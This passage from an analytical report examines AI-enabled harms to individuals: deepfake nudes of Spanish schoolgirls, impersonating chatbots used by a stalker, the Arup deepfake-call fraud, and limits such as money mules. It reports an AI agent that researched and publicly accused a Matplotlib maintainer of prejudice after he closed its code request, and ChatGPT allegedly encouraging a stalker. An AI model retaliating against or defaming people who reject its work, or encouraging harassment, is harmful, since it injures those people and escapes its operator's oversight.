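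Darien entered an Alford plea, accepting that prosecutors could prove their case but not admitting guilt. He received four months in jail for disturbing school operations. Eiswert now runs a middle school and has settled a lawsuit against the school system, according to CBS News' *Former Baltimore County athletic official gets 20 years in prison*. The 20-year sentence in that headline is Darien's, for unrelated sexual crimes against children. CBS News' *Former Pikesville assistant principal sues over racist deepfake audio recording* reports that a second person is now suing Darien and the school system. The recording mentioned her only briefly, but she says it damaged her reputation too.

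### Pictures of schoolgirls in Almendralejo

Sánchez Benítez (2025), in *¿Es posible sancionar penalmente en España la difusión de las deepfakes pornográficas?*, reports a juvenile court's findings about a case in Almendralejo, a town of about 30,000 people in south-western Spain. In August or September 2023, several boys copied photographs of 20 girls aged 11 to 15 from the girls' social media profiles. They used at least two AI apps, found through links on a messaging service, to combine the girls' faces with naked bodies. They shared the pictures in two WhatsApp groups.

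According to press reports, one girl swore to her parents that she had done nothing. Another learned about her picture from a friend, after others had already seen it. A mother quoted in Irish Legal News' *Spain* said many girls had severe anxiety attacks and kept quiet because they feared people would blame them. Another mother said in a report republished by Citi Newsroom (2023) that some would not leave their homes. The boys did not need to do anything more after sharing the pictures to cause this harm.

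According to KTVZ, an American broadcaster, one mother told a Spanish television channel that a boy had asked her daughter for money and, when the girl refused, had sent her a fake nude picture of herself. Because the girl did not pay, this extortion attempt would count as a failure in crime figures based on money lost, even though she received the picture.

In June 2024 the court held 15 minors responsible for 20 offences of degrading treatment and 20 of distributing child pornography. The judge gave each a year of supervised probation, with lessons on sexuality, equality and the responsible use of technology, and ordered their phones returned with the contents erased. In 2025 the Spanish data protection agency fined one person €2,000 for distributing the pictures. It reduced the fine to €1,200 because the person admitted responsibility and paid voluntarily. The Star's *Spain issues fine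 for AI-generated sexual images of minors* (2025) reports that Spanish media called the fine Europe's first financial penalty for such content. Sánchez Benítez identifies the person as one of the 15, and doubts whether the law allows a second punishment for the same act.

The published findings don't separate boys who used the apps from boys who only passed pictures on, so the 15 can't all be counted as people who made deepfakes. The distinction made little difference to the girls, because either act could put a picture in front of their classmates.

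### Chatbots that posed as a real woman

James Florence Jr., an IT worker in Massachusetts, harassed more than a dozen women he knew between 2008 and 2024. He posted fake sexual pictures of the women with their names and home addresses, and encouraged strangers to contact them. A federal judge sentenced him to nine years in prison in July 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025).

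He also set up at least three chatbots using one woman's name, image and personal details. They held sexual conversations with strangers and told them how to contact or find her. 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform* quotes an allegation that one chatbot could give a user her real address and then invite him over.

A chatbot impersonating someone can answer many strangers at once, even while the man who set it up is asleep, whereas with a fake profile he has to answer each one himself. But Florence had already spent years impersonating women without chatbots, and he invited strangers to another victim's home by posting her address under a false persona. In his case, AI added reach and saved labour, but he was already capable of this kind of harm.

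The exposure did harm before any stranger acted, because a woman who knows that such a chatbot is giving out her address has good reason to be afraid. Some strangers then added to the harm by demanding real sexual pictures and threatening to send the fakes to the women's friends and employers. Prosecutors said that one victim had received at least 60 distressing messages or calls, Boston 25 News reported, and many of the women were still receiving them when the judge sentenced Florence. The Justice Department's account describes messages from strangers but no visits.

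Florence did have unusual skills. He had worked for ten years at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, and used what he knew to hide his identity. He didn't need that expertise to make the pictures and chatbots, but it may help explain how he continued for 16 years, since more people can do this kind of harm once than can keep doing it without getting caught.

James Strahler, an Ohio man, harassed at least six women from December 2024 to June 2025. He sent one victim's co-workers an AI-made video that seemed to show her having sex with her father. His phone held more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based models, according to K99.1FM's *Man accused of cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene material learns punishment*. He received a 15-year sentence in the first prosecution under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, though his crimes also included threats of violence and obscene material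 depicting children.

Sometimes a perpetrator can cause harm without sending the picture to anyone else. In early 2025 Joshua Stilman, a Michigan man, made AI nudes of a woman with nearly 100,000 social media followers. The US Department of Justice says he threatened to release them to those followers unless she kept answering his messages. She was under threat as soon as she read this. Because Stilman wanted replies rather than money, he avoided the problem of collecting a payment, which often stops fraudsters.

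### A fake meeting and real money

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. It concerned a secret transaction, and the employee suspected phishing, but stopped doubting after joining a video call where the chief financial officer and several colleagues appeared to be present. All of them were fakes, which police believed the fraudsters had made from publicly available footage. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling about HK$200 million (roughly US$25 million).

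Arup had not yet lost any money when the call ended. The employee still had to believe the instructions and have the authority to pay, the banks had to let the payments through, and the thieves had to get the money out before anyone noticed. The five accounts received an average of about HK$40 million each. Many people could clone a voice, but far fewer have a bank account that can take in that much and pass it on without being frozen.

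Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, two researchers at Microsoft, explained why this last stage can be the hardest in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2012). Their subject was the theft of bank passwords, but the reasoning applies more widely:

1. A transfer that a thief makes with a stolen password is usually reversible, because the account holder can report it and the bank can take the money back.
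2. The thief therefore has to turn it into something irreversible, such as cash.
3. To do this, thieves recruit a "mule", who receives the stolen money in their own account and sends it on by a method that nobody can reverse. When the bank cancels the first transfer, the mule bears the loss.
4. A mule's account is soon useless, so thieves run out of mules long before they run out of passwords.

A shortage of money mules can limit the uplift from AI, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a gang can deceive 1,000 people but has only 20 mules, who can each handle three transfers, so it can complete 60 thefts. If a better AI system lets it deceive 2,000 people, it can still complete only 60. The extra deception adds to the harm only if the gang finds more mules or picks richer victims.

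Florêncio and Herley's argument is weaker for a case like Arup. They were writing about transfers that the account holder had not authorised, whereas the Arup employee made the payments, and payments that a customer chose to make are often harder to reverse. Some scammers also ask for gift cards or cryptocurrency, so the payment is irreversible from the start. The need to cash out is therefore likely to limit large thefts through banks more than small scams paid in gift cards.

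This step is still a bottleneck in a chain that involves no laboratory work. The experiments on cloned voices and phishing emails ended before reaching it.

### When someone comes in person

Brett Dadig, a would-be influencer from near Pittsburgh, harassed 11 women in five states between May and November 2025. Several of them worked at gyms. According to the US Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026), he used the internet to post pictures of women without their consent, reveal names and locations, and speak of breaking his victims' jaws. He also came uninvited to their homes and workplaces and followed some of them as they left. When gyms banned him and people reported him to the police in one city, he moved to another. He received 46 months in prison, according to CBS News' *Self-proclaimed Pittsburgh influencer sentenced to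 nearly 4 years in prison*.

A woman who read his threats or found her name and location in his posts had reason to fear him wherever he was. His visits caused separate harm because they put the women within his reach and showed them that he would act on what he said.

The visits were physical steps, but almost anyone has the skills to drive to a gym. The visits took time and raised his risk of arrest. Two of the women obtained protection orders, and he violated both. Such orders work by making a person less willing to come, so they fail against someone who no longer cares about the consequences.

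Dadig both exposed the women and visited them, so the case can't show that publishing a location brings an attacker. He already knew where he had met them. A stranger would depend more on the published information, like whoever damaged the car in the Hong Kong Privacy Commissioner's example after its registration details appeared online.

Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says* reports prosecutors' allegation that ChatGPT encouraged the defendant to continue his podcast despite critics and to visit more gyms to find women. If so, the chatbot gave him no new abilities but may have made him more willing to use those he had. An estimate of how many people are capable of such harassment would leave this effect out. It is hard to know how he would have behaved without the chatbot. His lawyer told the court that he had been severely mentally ill, and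 TribLive, a Pittsburgh news site, reports that he had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder and three hospital stays that autumn.

The best-known death from a false emergency call did not involve AI, but it shows that a caller can cause such harm from far away. In December 2017 a man in Los Angeles phoned police in Wichita, Kansas, and falsely said he had shot his father and was holding hostages. He gave an address connected with a quarrel between two video-game players. An officer shot and killed Andrew Finch, who lived there and had nothing to do with the quarrel. The caller never left California. Far more people could make such a call than could count on it to kill someone, because most such calls do not end in a death.

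### An attack by an AI agent

On 11 February 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database), Scott Shambaugh became the target of a hostile article that perhaps no human had asked for. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun had proposed a small improvement to the code. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* reports that Shambaugh closed the request, in line with a policy that required human contributors.

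The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The Decoder reports that the agent had researched his background before publishing the post. If the agent acted on its own, no person chose the target, wrote the attack or delivered it.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously a few days later. In The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he calls the project a "social experiment" to test whether an agent could contribute to open-source software without help. He says he neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared, and he has apologised, but he has an obvious reason to play down his part. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* points out that much of the apparently impressive AI behaviour on a social network meant for AI agents was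 clearly the work of humans.

The harm seems to have been smaller than in the other cases. Readers saw the accusations at once, but Shambaugh worried more that such posts could hurt people when they apply for jobs. That would happen only if an employer found the post and took it seriously. He also lost some of his privacy by telling the story publicly.

If the operator ordered the post, this was ordinary harassment with a new tool, and he counts as one willing actor. If he didn't, he still counts as a capable actor, because somebody had to set up the agent and give it accounts. But an estimate that counts only people both able and willing to do harm would leave him out. For cases like this, the relevant number is how many people let agents publish without checking what they write.

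That number could be small and still lead to many attacks. Suppose 1,000 people each run ten unsupervised agents, and one agent in 1,000 attacks somebody in a given month. That would make ten attacks that month that no human intended. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real rate. Adding the 10,000 agents to the number of human actors would be a mistake, though, because shutting out one operator would stop all ten of his agents.

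### Which cases become public

The Almendralejo pictures became national news largely because of one girl's mother, Miriam Al Adib. Citi Newsroom reports that she was a gynaecologist who already had a prominent social media profile and used it to publicise the case. Without her, the case might have remained a matter for the school. Shambaugh also published his own account of what the agent did. Victims who are ashamed or have no audience are less likely to appear in case reports.

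Known cases probably exaggerate the typical harm, because reporters will cover a case with 20 victims or a loss of HK$200 million but usually not one picture shown to two friends. Known cases may also misrepresent perpetrators, because the most careful ones are the least likely to end up in court. The reporting can also be wrong. The technology site Ars Technica withdrew an article about the Shambaugh case because it contained quotations that an AI system had made up.

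Failed attempts are harder still to find. One became public in July 2024, when Bloomberg reported that a Ferrari executive had received a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive. The caller hung up when asked to name a book the chief executive had recently recommended. Companies have little reason to announce such calls, so nobody knows how many attempts fail for each one that succeeds, as the Arup call did.

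Comparing known cases of person-directed misuse with those of weapons work is risky because failed weapons work is more likely to leave evidence. Someone who fails to make a poison may leave chemicals and equipment for the police to find, and people still study Aum Shinrikyo's failed anthrax attack decades later. After a failed attempt to clone a voice, the person can delete the file and leave nothing to count. A list of public cases would therefore make person-directed misuse seem to succeed more often than it does.
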